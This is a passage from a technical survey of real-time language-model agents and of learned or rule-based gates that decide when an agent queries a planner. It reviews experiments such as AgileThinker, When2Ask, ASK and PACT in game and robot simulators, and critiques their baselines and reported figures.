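Response times measured in seconds depend on the hardware and on how busy the server is. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by measuring time in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one after another. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game moves one step every time the model has had the chance to write a fixed number of tokens, such as 8,000. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default one.

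The gym has three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, food appears and disappears, and greedy moves can trap the snake. In Overcooked, the agent cooks with a scripted partner. Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- A fast agent, DeepSeek-V3, answers briefly at every step.
- A slow agent, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length over one state, however many steps that takes, and then carries out a series of actions.
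- *AgileThinker* runs both models at once. R1 reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, V3 receives the latest state together with R1's unfinished reasoning, and chooses the action.

The main difference from RRARA is that the executor can use unfinished reasoning, not just completed plans and corrections. Much of this reasoning remains useful after the positions in it are out of date. In a game of Snake, for example, R1 worked out from an old state that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision, and V3 used this to steer towards safer food.

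The scores below are averages over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per game step | Fast agent | Slow agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow agent is best when the game is slow but almost useless when it is fast. AgileThinker's scores fall much less as the game speeds up, although in Snake at 4,000 tokens the fast agent alone scored higher (0.48 against 0.42). AgileThinker's advantage does not depend on having twice the computing power, because it still beat either model alone at 8,000 tokens when its two models took turns and together wrote no more tokens than a single model. In that test it scored 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 in the three games.

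The share of each step reserved for V3 needs tuning. With only 500 tokens, V3 had too little time to use the guidance. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a program that chooses the actions, much as SGRL has its planner write a goal program. This approach scored 0.96 in Freeway at 16,000 tokens, slightly above AgileThinker, because a short search finds the best crossing. Its score never rose above 0.23 in Snake or 0.58 in Overcooked, where good play is hard to reduce to a short program.

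These games move much more slowly than a fire. DeepSeek's models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens correspond to more than six minutes per game step. At that speed, a 50-second fire scene in HAZARD would end after the model had generated about 1,100 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with real six-minute steps, and AgileThinker kept its lead, but this doesn't show that the design would work for a robot, because its fast half is also a large language model, which is far slower than a policy network.

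### Training for a running clock

A slow model can also help a fast one before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, try other moves from saved positions with the clock stopped, and write short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. They kept new instructions only if these raised Jev's score on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average with the clock running rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without calls to GPT-6.1 Sol during play. Like SGRL, this approach does the planning in advance, but it needs an environment that can return to saved positions.

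Xu and colleagues trained the acting model itself, which has four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on recorded trips through their simulated city, with a fixed delay of 3 seconds before every action. Some of the trips came from an expert program with access to the simulator's internal state, and others from an earlier version of the trained model. On 16 new tasks, run twice each, the trained model reached its destination 87.5% of the time, compared with 25% before training. Collisions per 100 metres fell from 17.8 to 2.0. A version that only imitated the expert arrived just as often but had 6.7 collisions per 100 metres, so learning from rewards mainly made the agent safer.

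With a fixed delay, a model does not have to decide how long to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a model to make that decision too. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. Their method has three components:

- **A running clock in training.** The game moves on after a set number of tokens, whether or not the model has answered, so the model experiences the cost of a late answer.
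- **New observations during reasoning.** Each new state goes into the model's context as soon as it occurs, so the model can revise its thinking before it acts.
- **A gradual increase in speed.** Training begins with 1,600 tokens per game step and shrinks this number every 40 training steps until it reaches the target. For a target of 50 tokens, each change is a cut of about a fifth.

The table shows how each addition changed the reward in Snake, where the maximum is 1. The first two columns are for new layouts of tasks the model had trained on, and the last is for a task it had never seen.

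| Training | 200 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step | 50 tokens, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clock | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + running clock | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The running clock makes the largest difference. New observations help most at moderate speed, when the model has enough tokens to use them. The gradual speed-up matters most in the fastest games, though it adds little there on the unseen task.

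Schneider and colleagues also sorted the failures in Frogger into two types. In a real-time error, a car hits the frog while the model is still thinking. In a logic error, the model moves the frog into danger. At 50 tokens per step, on an unseen task that required crossing the road and coming back, the results were:

| Training | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clock | 100% | 0% | 0% |
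| Fixed limit on thinking | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Full method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained with a frozen clock reasoned too long every time. The model with a fixed limit always answered in time but was often wrong. The full method reduced both kinds of error by letting the model reason longer when the situation allowed. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed limit did slightly better, with a 97.2% win rate against 94.6% for the full method, so the extra training helps only when time is short.

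AgileThinker did much worse than the full method in these tests, losing 60% of its reward on familiar tasks as the tokens per step fell from 400 to 50. However, both halves of this version used the small model trained with a frozen clock, whereas Wen and colleagues had tested AgileThinker with DeepSeek's much larger models.

At DeepSeek's speed, 50 tokens would take about 2.4 seconds, which is close to the pace of HAZARD. But Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games, and they measured time only in tokens. The gradual speed-up also requires a world that can run slowly at first, and they point out that the physical world can't be slowed down.

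## When2Ask: training a policy to decide when to query

SGA-ACR queries its planner every 100 steps, and RRARA queries when a staleness score reaches 0.6. A person chose the number in both systems. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM*, instead trained a small network as a *gate*, a policy that decides at each step whether to query the planner. Their system, When2Ask, dates from 2023 and is an early example of a trained gate.

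The idea goes back to Sutton and colleagues' result on interrupting options. When2Ask does not need the option values that their proof requires, because its gate learns from reward when to interrupt.

### A policy with two actions

When2Ask has a planner, an executor (Hu and colleagues call it the actor) and a *mediator* between them. The planner is Vicuna, an open language model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters depending on the task. The executor runs one option at a time. In MiniGrid, it has four kinds of hand-written options: explore, go to an object, pick up an object, and toggle an object (to unlock a door, for example). The mediator contains the gate and a translator that writes the state description.

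At each step, the gate receives the difference between the current and previous observations, and takes into account which option is running. It has two actions, "ask" and "do not ask". If it does not ask, the executor continues with its option. If it asks, the translator lists the objects in view and what the agent carries, and the planner's answer replaces the current plan.

Hu and colleagues trained the gate with PPO and treated the planner as part of the environment. The gate's parameters θ maximise

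Σₜ [γᵗrₜ − λ · 1(yₜ = Ask and ωₜ = ωₜ₋₁)]

Here rₜ is the task reward, yₜ is the gate's decision and ωₜ is the active option at step t. 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gate therefore receives a penalty λ whenever it queries the planner and gets back the option that was already running.

Suppose that a query returns a different plan with probability q, and that a different plan raises the expected reward by Δ on average. Ignoring discounting, a query is worth sending when

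qΔ > (1 − q)λ

With invented values of λ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.2, the gate should query when the chance of a new plan exceeds about 5%. That chance is close to zero in an empty part of the room and jumps when a key comes into view.

### Results in MiniGrid

In all five MiniGrid tasks, the agent has to open a locked door in a room it has not yet seen. ColoredDoorKey has several keys, and only the one that matches the door's colour works. In MovingObstacle, obstacles move around the room and can block the way. Hu and colleagues compared the gate with three other ways of timing queries. The first uses fixed rules, querying the planner when an option is complete or has run for 100 steps. The second queries at every step, and the third queries at each step with a probability of 50%. The figures are averages over 500 test episodes, 100 for each of five training runs.

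| Task | Timing of queries | Queries | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredDoorKey | Fixed rules | 2.0 | 75.5 | 43% |
| | Every step | 62.0 | 62.0 | 49% |
| | Random | 23.8 | 44.6 | 81% |
| | Trained gate | 3.3 | 47.9 | 83% |
| MovingObstacle | Fixed rules | 2.3 | 82.4 | 43% |
| | Every step | 39.5 | 39.5 | 94% |
| | Random | 20.7 | 44.9 | 93% |
| | Trained gate | 6.9 | 48.6 | 92% |

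The gate's success rates are too close to those of random timing to tell the two apart, but it needs a seventh as many queries in ColoredDoorKey and a third as many in MovingObstacle. In the two easiest tasks, every method except the fixed rules succeeded every time, and the gate used about four queries, compared with about 26 when asking at every step.

The fixed rules fail because they don't let the agent act on what it discovers. The explore option moves the agent to the top-left corner and then sweeps the room row by row until everything is visible. In one ColoredDoorKey episode, the yellow key came into view early in the sweep. Under the fixed rules, the agent would have finished the sweep anyway, and such detours often use up the time limit. The trained gate queried the planner as soon as the key appeared, and the planner returned an instruction for the executor to pick it up.

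Querying at every step seriously hurts performance only in ColoredDoorKey. Hu and colleagues trace some of the failures to the translator. In their example, the agent carries a purple key and needs the yellow one, so it turns left to put the purple key down. The translator lists objects without their positions, so the state description is the same before and after the turn. The planner repeats its instruction, and the agent gets stuck. The trained gate learned not to query at this point, so the executor could finish picking up the yellow key.

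The results with random querying fit this explanation. An agent stuck in a loop needs only a few consecutive steps without a query to get out, and random timing soon produces them. Asking again when the description hasn't changed doesn't help, because the planner is likely to repeat its mistake. If occasional bad plans were the main cause of failure, 24 queries per episode should still do considerable harm.

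A simpler rule could avoid both failures by querying the planner only when the state description changes. It would trigger a query at once for the yellow key and none for the turn to the left. Hu and colleagues did not compare against this rule, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit requires a trained gate.

### The hand-off problem in Habitat

Hu and colleagues also tested When2Ask in Habitat, a realistic 3D simulator of homes. A robot with wheels and one arm has to pick up an object, such as an apple, and place it in the kitchen sink. Its three options are navigate, pick and place. Each is a policy that the researchers trained separately with reinforcement learning and then froze. Tested individually, navigate succeeded 84% of the time, pick 92% and place 91%.

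| Timing of queries | Picks up object | Brings it to the sink | Places it in the sink | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.8% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Random | 7.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 295.6 |
| Trained gate | 53.6% | 46.4% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

If the options worked as well in sequence as they do alone, the robot would pick up the object in about 77% of attempts (0.84 × 0.92) and complete the task in about 59%. With the fixed rules, it picks up the object in only 10.8%. Most of the loss comes from the *hand-off problem*, in which one option ends in a state from which the next cannot succeed. In Sutton and colleagues' terms, the state where "navigate" stops lies outside the start set of "pick". In Hu and colleagues' example, the robot passes a spot with a good view of the apple but finishes navigating where it can't see it, and the pick fails. The trained gate queried the planner at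 the earlier spot, the planner returned "pick", and the robot succeeded.

Random timing also allows interruptions, but it did worse than the fixed rules. One likely reason is that the robot resets its arm every time it switches options. With almost 300 queries per episode, a planner that switches back and forth would keep undoing the arm's progress.

The size of the gap should be treated with some caution. The researchers trained the gate ten times and tested only the best result, in 250 trials, so 35.6% is higher than a typical training run would achieve. The fixed rules were also a weak baseline because they queried the planner only once per episode, so it could never correct the plan.

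Designers can also solve the hand-off problem by improving the skills. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022) let the robot's base move during picking and placing, so that it can correct a poor stopping place. They also trained the navigation skill to reach any suitable region instead of one exact point. These changes raised average success over three long household tasks in Habitat to 63%, compared with 50% for their best baseline. The skills ran in a fixed, correct order, without a language model. However, a skill is harder to learn if it has to start from too many states, and it cannot succeed from some of them. Interrupting a skill needs no retraining and can be combined with this approach, but it works only if the robot happens to pass through a good state and the gate responds to it.

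### A penalty for repeated plans only

When2Ask penalizes a query only when the planner's answer repeats the current option. If the planner alternates between "explore" and "go to the yellow key" each time the gate queries it, every answer differs from the current option, so the gate is never penalized, however many queries it sends. In the inequality above, q is then 1 and the penalty disappears, so any expected gain justifies a query. The task reward still discourages querying if the switching slows the agent down, but nothing accounts for the money or computing time that queries use. Conversely, a query that usefully confirms the current plan incurs the full penalty.

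A fixed penalty c for every query would close the gap. The gate would then query when qΔ > c, whether or not the planner is consistent. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar penalty with a single language model that both plans and acts. At each step the model can write a new plan before acting or keep the old one, and training penalizes each new plan in proportion to its length.

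Their analysis divides the cost of planning into tokens, waiting time and instability. They model the last as

C = k · f · (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning is thus harmless with perfect plans and increasingly harmful as they get worse. The formula is only conceptual, and training doesn't use it, but their experiments support the general picture. With a 70-billion-parameter model, performance in Crafter and in a graph-search task peaked when the model planned at intermediate intervals. Planning at every step did worse, and in the graph search it also led to the most backtracking.

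Prompting the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on examples that mixed steps with and without plans, and then used reinforcement learning. The agent that could plan did worse than one that only acted when it was trained without the examples, but did better when trained with them. It then slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without this training (0.387 against 0.379) while producing 85% fewer tokens.

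Designers can also limit changes of plan directly. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-set gate that requires a minimum number of steps between queries and a minimum lifetime for each new plan, with exceptions after repeated failures.

### Waiting time that the training ignores

Hu and colleagues name reasoning time among the costs of frequent queries, but their objective contains no delay. The planner's answer takes effect in the step in which the gate asked for it. The reported numbers allow a rough correction. Suppose that the agent stands still during a query and that each query takes as long as L steps. An average MovingObstacle episode then lasts

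- 39.5 + 39.5L steps with a query at every step
- 48.6 + 6.9L steps with the trained gate

The gate is slower if answers are instant, but faster once a query takes more than about 0.3 of a step. With a latency of 40 steps, episodes would last about 326 steps with the gate and 1,620 with the other method. The calculation is optimistic for both methods because it assumes that the obstacles stop moving while the planner works. Even with the gate, about 85% of the 326 steps are waiting time. A gate trained with this delay would probably ask less often than one trained with instant answers.

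Success rates can hide this problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, also in Habitat, a robot without a planning budget reached its destination every time, although 85.5% of its planning calls missed their 2.5-second deadline. Shortening the planner's input text reduced the share of missed deadlines to 4.7%.

### Timing or number of queries?

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, random timing uses far more queries than the trained gate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good timing from the effect of sending fewer queries. The experiments lack a control in which a random gate sends as many queries as the trained one.

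*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) reports such a control for a different gate. The system predicts the language model's possible answers before querying it, and estimates how much each would improve on what the agent would do anyway. It sends the query only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set threshold. The advice consists of single actions, not subgoals, and a separate check decides whether the agent carries it out. The researchers tested the system on two tasks from BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with written instructions, using language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each agent learned over 60 episodes, and every experiment was repeated 20 times.

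In the first task, GoToObj, with the smaller model, the agent earned an average return of 0.093 without queries. Querying at every step lowered this to 0.056, because poor advice kept overriding an improving policy. With the gate, the return was 0.122, with 75 queries over the whole run instead of about 3,400. In the second task, GoToLocal, the gate gave no benefit but still sent about 60 queries.

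Shihab and colleagues then used the same number of queries with a random gate and with a schedule that made them all early in training.

| Task and model | Gate | Random timing | Early schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5 billion | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| GoToObj, 7 billion | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5 billion | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| GoToLocal, 7 billion | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.105 |

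The gate reliably beat random timing in only one of the four cases and never reliably beat the early schedule. Most of its benefit came from asking rarely on a task where advice helps, not from choosing the right moments.

This result doesn't transfer directly to When2Ask. Shihab and colleagues' agent was still learning to act, so early advice was the most valuable. When2Ask's options are fixed, and the right moment to ask depends on when a key or a door comes into view. A random gate with 3.3 queries per ColoredDoorKey episode would ask about once every 14 steps, so the agent would often waste that many steps after seeing the key. Good timing probably matters more in When2Ask, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

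A gate can also use the agent's own confidence. *WhatWhen2Ask* (Thirumalai, 2025) lets an agent query larger models when its confidence is low, which raised its success rate in a simulated home from 38% to 54% with queries in fewer than 6% of steps.

### A gate that pays for planning time

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) included planning time in the gate's reward. Their planner is A*, a classical search algorithm, rather than a language model, and it has an exact model of the environment. The executor is a *reactive policy*, a set of four neural networks that imitate the planner and choose an action immediately. Labiosa and Hanna trained it on only half of the layouts in each environment, so it does well on those and often fails on the rest.

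The gate, trained with PPO, chooses between taking one reactive action and computing a short, medium or long plan. Each action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan of k steps takes another αk units. With the default α = 0.5, computing and executing a ten-step plan takes 15 units, while ten reactive actions take 10. The gate is trained only to reach the goal in the least time, so it should plan when the reactive policy would waste more time than planning takes.

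The gate's input consists of the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and the gate's own previous choice, for each of the last four decisions. For tasks with a continuous range of movements, the uncertainty is the amount by which the four networks disagree. The input leaves out observations of the environment because unfamiliar layouts might make the gate as unreliable as the reactive policy.

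The table gives the average time to reach the goal, including planning time, so lower is better. The last column shows the fixed plan length that did best in each environment.

| Environment | Trained gate | Reactive policy only | Best single plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (pushing boxes onto targets) | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) |
| Fetch (robot arm among obstacles) | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) |
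| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) |

The gate did best in all five environments, by varying margins. It more than halved the time in Fetch, where it left 77% of decisions to the reactive policy. In DoorKey and Navigation, it saved only 8% and 4% compared with always using the best plan length. However, a designer wouldn't know that length in advance, and a wrong choice can add a lot of time. In Box Push, always using short plans took 306 units.

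Labiosa and Hanna also removed the gate's inputs one at a time. Removing the uncertainty raised the average time across the five environments from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing the history raised it to 43.5. The uncertainty mattered most in Box Push, where a wrong push can make the task impossible. In Fetch and the Maze, removing it raised the time by about 30%. This made the gate slightly slower in the Maze than the best single plan length (25.0 against 24.5), which it had previously beaten.

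When the penalty for planning rose, the gate planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It had learned when to plan, but not to shorten its plans. A small amount of noise in the actions, however, cut the share of long plans from about 20% to 5%, because errors build up when the agent follows a long plan without checking the environment.

This setup penalizes waiting, which When2Ask's objective does not, but it leaves out three difficulties of using a language model as the planner. The A* planner is reliable, so the gate never has to learn that another query may do harm, as When2Ask's gate did in ColoredDoorKey. The environment doesn't change while the planner works, so a delay takes up time but never makes a plan out of date. The gate also can't interrupt a plan once it has started, although Hu and colleagues' robot was able to pick up the apple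 only because its plan could be interrupted.

Labiosa and Hanna tested a gate whose executor keeps improving, which fixed options rule out. In Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, they trained the reactive policy on the planner's actions while the gate was learning. The gate called the planner mainly in unfamiliar states, which produced training data where the reactive policy was weak. As the policy's uncertainty fell, the gate called the planner less often, and by the end of training it used only the reactive policy.

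## ASK and PACT: querying when the policy is unsure, then keeping to a plan

When2Ask has to train its gate. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) introduced ASK ("Adaptive Safety through Knowledge"), which instead uses a fixed rule to query the language model whenever the policy is unsure of its next move. The executor is an already trained PPO policy, and neither it nor the language model needs further training. ASK's language model proposes single moves instead of subgoals. PACT, a later system from largely the same group, has the language model plan a whole route, which the agent then follows.

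The ASK and PACT experiments both use FrozenLake, a grid of ice squares with holes in it that the player must cross from one corner to the opposite one. Reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into a hole ends the episode with 0, so the average reward is the share of maps solved. In the default version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page, the ice is slippery, and the player moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. The ASK experiments used the version without slipping.

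### Measuring doubt with dropout

Dropout switches off random units in a neural network. It normally runs only during training, but ASK keeps it on while the agent acts. At each step, ASK runs the same observation through the policy network 100 times, with a random 20% of units off each time, and gets 100 slightly different sets of probabilities for the four moves. Let pᵢ(a) be the probability of action a in pass i, and p̄(a) its average over the N = 100 passes.

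*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of experience. It shows up as disagreement between the passes:

Uₑ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log[pᵢ(a)/p̄(a)]

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the situation itself, for instance when two moves are equally good. It shows up as indecision within each pass:

Uₐ = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a)

ASK adds the two and queries the language model when the sum reaches a threshold τ. The sum simplifies to −Σₐ p̄(a) log p̄(a), the entropy of the average probabilities. With four possible moves, it lies between 0 and log 4 (about 1.39).

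Suppose the average is 50% for "down" and 50% for "right". If every pass gives 50/50, Uₑ is 0 and Uₐ is 0.69. If half the passes give 100% to "down" and the other half give 100% to "right", Uₑ is 0.69 and Uₐ is 0. ASK treats the two cases alike because Uₑ + Uₐ is the same in both. The first is often harmless, since on open ice both moves may lead to the goal equally fast, but the second suggests that the policy has not learned what to do here. Neither measure detects a bad move that all 100 passes choose with 100% probability, because both are then zero.

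When the gate opens, the language model receives the positions of the agent and the goal, the squares up to two steps away in each direction, and the policy's chosen move as a suggestion. It answers with one move, and if that move is valid, it replaces the policy's.

### What the 0.95 covers

Monteiro and colleagues tested ASK with seven Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The policy alone solved 93% of new 6×6 maps, 86% of 7×7 maps and 79% of 8×8 maps when tested on the size it had trained on. ASK came within two percentage points of these results with every model except the one with 3 billion parameters, which lowered the 8×8 result to 71%. The other models hardly ever changed the policy's move. ASK queried the smallest model on 50% to 59% of steps, but the model's answer differed from the policy's choice on at most 0.3%.

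The researchers then took the policy trained on 8×8 maps and tested it on smaller ones, where it failed almost every time.

| Test maps | Policy alone | 1.5 billion | 3 to 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

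The 0.95 transfer reward in the paper's abstract applies only to the two largest models on the smallest maps, which have 16 squares.

These tests also provide little evidence about selective querying, because the gate was open on 100% of steps in all of them. A large language model chose every move, with a suggestion from a policy that almost never reached the goal. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination, since language models alone scored near zero on their test maps. But those language-only tests used maps of the trained sizes, and the same models alone solved 60% to 80% of the 6×6 maps in the validation set. Two random sets of maps should not differ that much. The missing control is the same prompt on the small maps without the policy's suggestion.

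ASK's validation and test runs probably used different settings. With the 32-billion-parameter model on 7×7 maps, ASK never queried the model on the validation maps and scored 0, but queried it at every step on the test maps and scored 0.58. A single threshold is unlikely to produce both results. Agents that got stuck also ran for 100 steps in validation but 61 in the test.

### Choosing the threshold

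An automatic search tuned τ separately for each model and map size. On maps of the trained size, the best value averaged 0.48 for the largest model and 1.08 for the 14-billion-parameter one, not far below the maximum of 1.39. The higher threshold reduced how often the policy queried the less reliable model. A good threshold therefore depends on the quality of the advice as well as on the policy's uncertainty, but ASK measures only the uncertainty. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) instead applies dropout to the language model to estimate how reliable its advice is, and reduces the advice's influence on the policy when the estimated reliability is low.

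Tuning also requires examples of the unfamiliar conditions that the gate is supposed to detect. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, derives candidate thresholds from the agent's confidence scores over 64 episodes in the training environment. It then picks the best threshold twice, once using true validation data and once using simulated data, for designers who have no true data.

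A well-timed query still fails if the prompt contains too little information. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applies the method to tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one of them, the MiniGrid task FourRooms, the agent has to find a goal in one of four connected rooms. With the original kind of prompt and models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, ASK sent a query on about a third of steps but almost never changed a move. Adding a map of the squares seen so far, a list of past moves and a very short reasoning step raised success from 55% to 70%, compared with 53% for the policy alone. In FourRooms, the map and the list had no effect without the reasoning step.

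In FourRooms, the larger model succeeded 69% of the time without any policy, so the gate mainly helped by cutting queries from every step to about a quarter of steps. The policy mattered more in DoorKey. On their own, the larger model succeeded 62% of the time, the smaller model never did, and the policy succeeded 89% of the time. The combined system reached 93% with either model.

### PACT: plan, check, then follow

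ASK's language model starts afresh at every query. PACT ("Plan, Align, Commit, Think"), which Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) present in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, has a two-billion-parameter model work out a complete route while the policy is already acting:

1. **Plan.** The planner receives the full map and a list of the moves that would lead into a hole or off the edge. It names one move. A hand-written *transition function*, a small program containing the rules of movement, computes the next square, and the planner names the next move from there. This continues until the simulated player reaches the goal or the plan reaches its maximum length.
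2. **Check.** PACT simulates the finished plan and tests whether every move is possible, whether any leads into a hole and whether the last one reaches the goal. If the plan fails, the planner receives a description of the error and tries again.
3. **Wait if unsure.** If the policy's epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.1 before a plan is ready, the agent stops and waits. After a time limit, the policy takes over again.
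4. **Align.** The plan starts from the first square, but the policy may have moved the agent since. The planner suggests moves one at a time until the agent reaches the nearest square on the planned route that it can get to.
5. **Commit.** The agent follows the rest of the plan, and the policy has no further influence. If the agent slips off the route, PACT repeats the alignment.

The researchers measured an average uncertainty of about 0.09 on validation maps and set the threshold just above it. Because PACT uses only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, a choice between two equally good moves does not make the agent wait. A finished plan takes over even if the policy is confident, so the threshold mainly affects when the agent waits.

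PACT's plans are usually slightly out of date when they arrive. The holes are in the same places and only the agent's position has changed, which the alignment step can correct for.

| Agent | 6×6 | 6×6, slippery | 8×8 | Language-model usage, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 58.4% |
| Policy alone (PPO) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 | – |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 26.7% |
| SayCan-style baseline | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59.7% |
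| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 100% |

All the systems with a language model used the same one. Gavenski and colleagues call the comparison with a SayCan-style baseline on slippery ice the most informative. PACT and the baseline consult the model about equally often, but PACT scores 0.93 and the baseline 0.53. The researchers attribute the gap to PACT's commitment to a plan.

### A suspicious row in the table

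PACT's result on slippery ice needs checking before anyone builds on it. A 6×6 map takes at least ten moves to cross, but PACT's episodes there averaged 9.5 steps. If 93% of them reached the goal, the successful episodes alone contribute at least 9.3 steps to that average. That leaves at most 0.2 steps per episode for detours, although the agent slipped often enough to replan 2.85 times per episode.

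The reward, the average length and the spread of lengths are also identical to those of the plain policy on the *non-slippery* 6×6 maps. A copying error would explain both oddities. The paper doesn't give the slip probability either, so readers can't work out what score is plausible.

The usage figures are hard to interpret too, because the paper doesn't define them. On 8×8 maps, PACT's usage was 81.2% with about one replan per episode, which suggests the figure is the share of moves that came from the language model. In that case, equal usage doesn't mean an equal number of queries, because PACT needs one query for each move in a plan and more for each correction.

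### Commitment or checking?

According to the paper's appendix, the adapted ASK baseline kept its original prompt, which covers only the nearby squares. In the SayCan-style system, the policy's value network scored each move that the language model proposed, replacing SayCan's separate value function for each skill. The appendix mentions no simulator or plan checker for either baseline. PACT therefore differs from both in several ways besides commitment, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

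On ice that isn't slippery, the checker alone could produce PACT's results. The transition function is exact there, so a plan that passes the check cannot fail. The agent gets the same outcome whether it follows that plan to the end or makes and checks a new one after every move. A program that has the map and the rules of movement doesn't need a language model. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, finds the shortest route across 64 squares almost instantly. The paper doesn't include it as a baseline.

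Other work shows that checking can help a lot by itself. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes letting a language model guess plans while outside programs accept or reject them. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in one test with up to 50 attempts and a checker, at a cost of $2.48. The checker guarantees that any answer it accepts is correct. In Crafter, SGA-ACR's plans likewise helped only when a critic chose among them.

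An experiment with four versions of PACT would distinguish between the two explanations. All four would use the same language model, map, list of unsafe moves and alignment step.

| | Plans not checked | Plans checked in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes one move, then replans** | Neither | Checking only |
| **Agent follows the whole plan** | Commitment only | PACT |

The bottom row should beat the top row if commitment is what matters, and the right column should beat the left if checking is what matters. The researchers would also have to count queries, because replanning after every move takes many more.

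The check's transition function assumes that the player never slips, so on slippery ice it counts a move past a hole as safe. Under the default rules, such a move has a one-in-three chance of ending the episode. Committing to a plan that ignores slipping does not reduce this risk, and the alignment step cannot bring back an agent that has fallen in. A checker that accounted for slipping could do better. With a hole on the right, for example, choosing "left" moves the player left, up or down, but never right.

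### What commitment saves

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying commitment alone. The tasks were to find a coin in nine rooms whose connections were hidden, and to move household objects between rooms with unknown contents. A cautious agent planned only as far as it had seen, while a committed agent guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned when an action failed.

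The two kinds of agent succeeded about equally often. In the coin task, the cautious agents had far fewer failed attempts. The committed agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model when they received reliable statistics, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. Without the statistics, they saved few calls. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reduction combines the effects of commitment and extra information. Checking is more valuable in FrozenLake, where a failed action can end the episode, than in these tasks, where it only uses up an attempt.

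Commitment can thus pay by saving queries and time, even if it doesn't make plans better. Tewari (2026) works out when in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, a mathematical analysis without experiments on real agents. After something goes wrong, an agent should repair its old plan instead of making a new one if

Δ + c_R + σD_R < c_P + σD_P

Here Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, c_R and c_P are the costs of repairing and replanning, and D_R and D_P are the numbers of actions that each changes. σ is the cost that each change imposes on other people or programs that rely on the plan.

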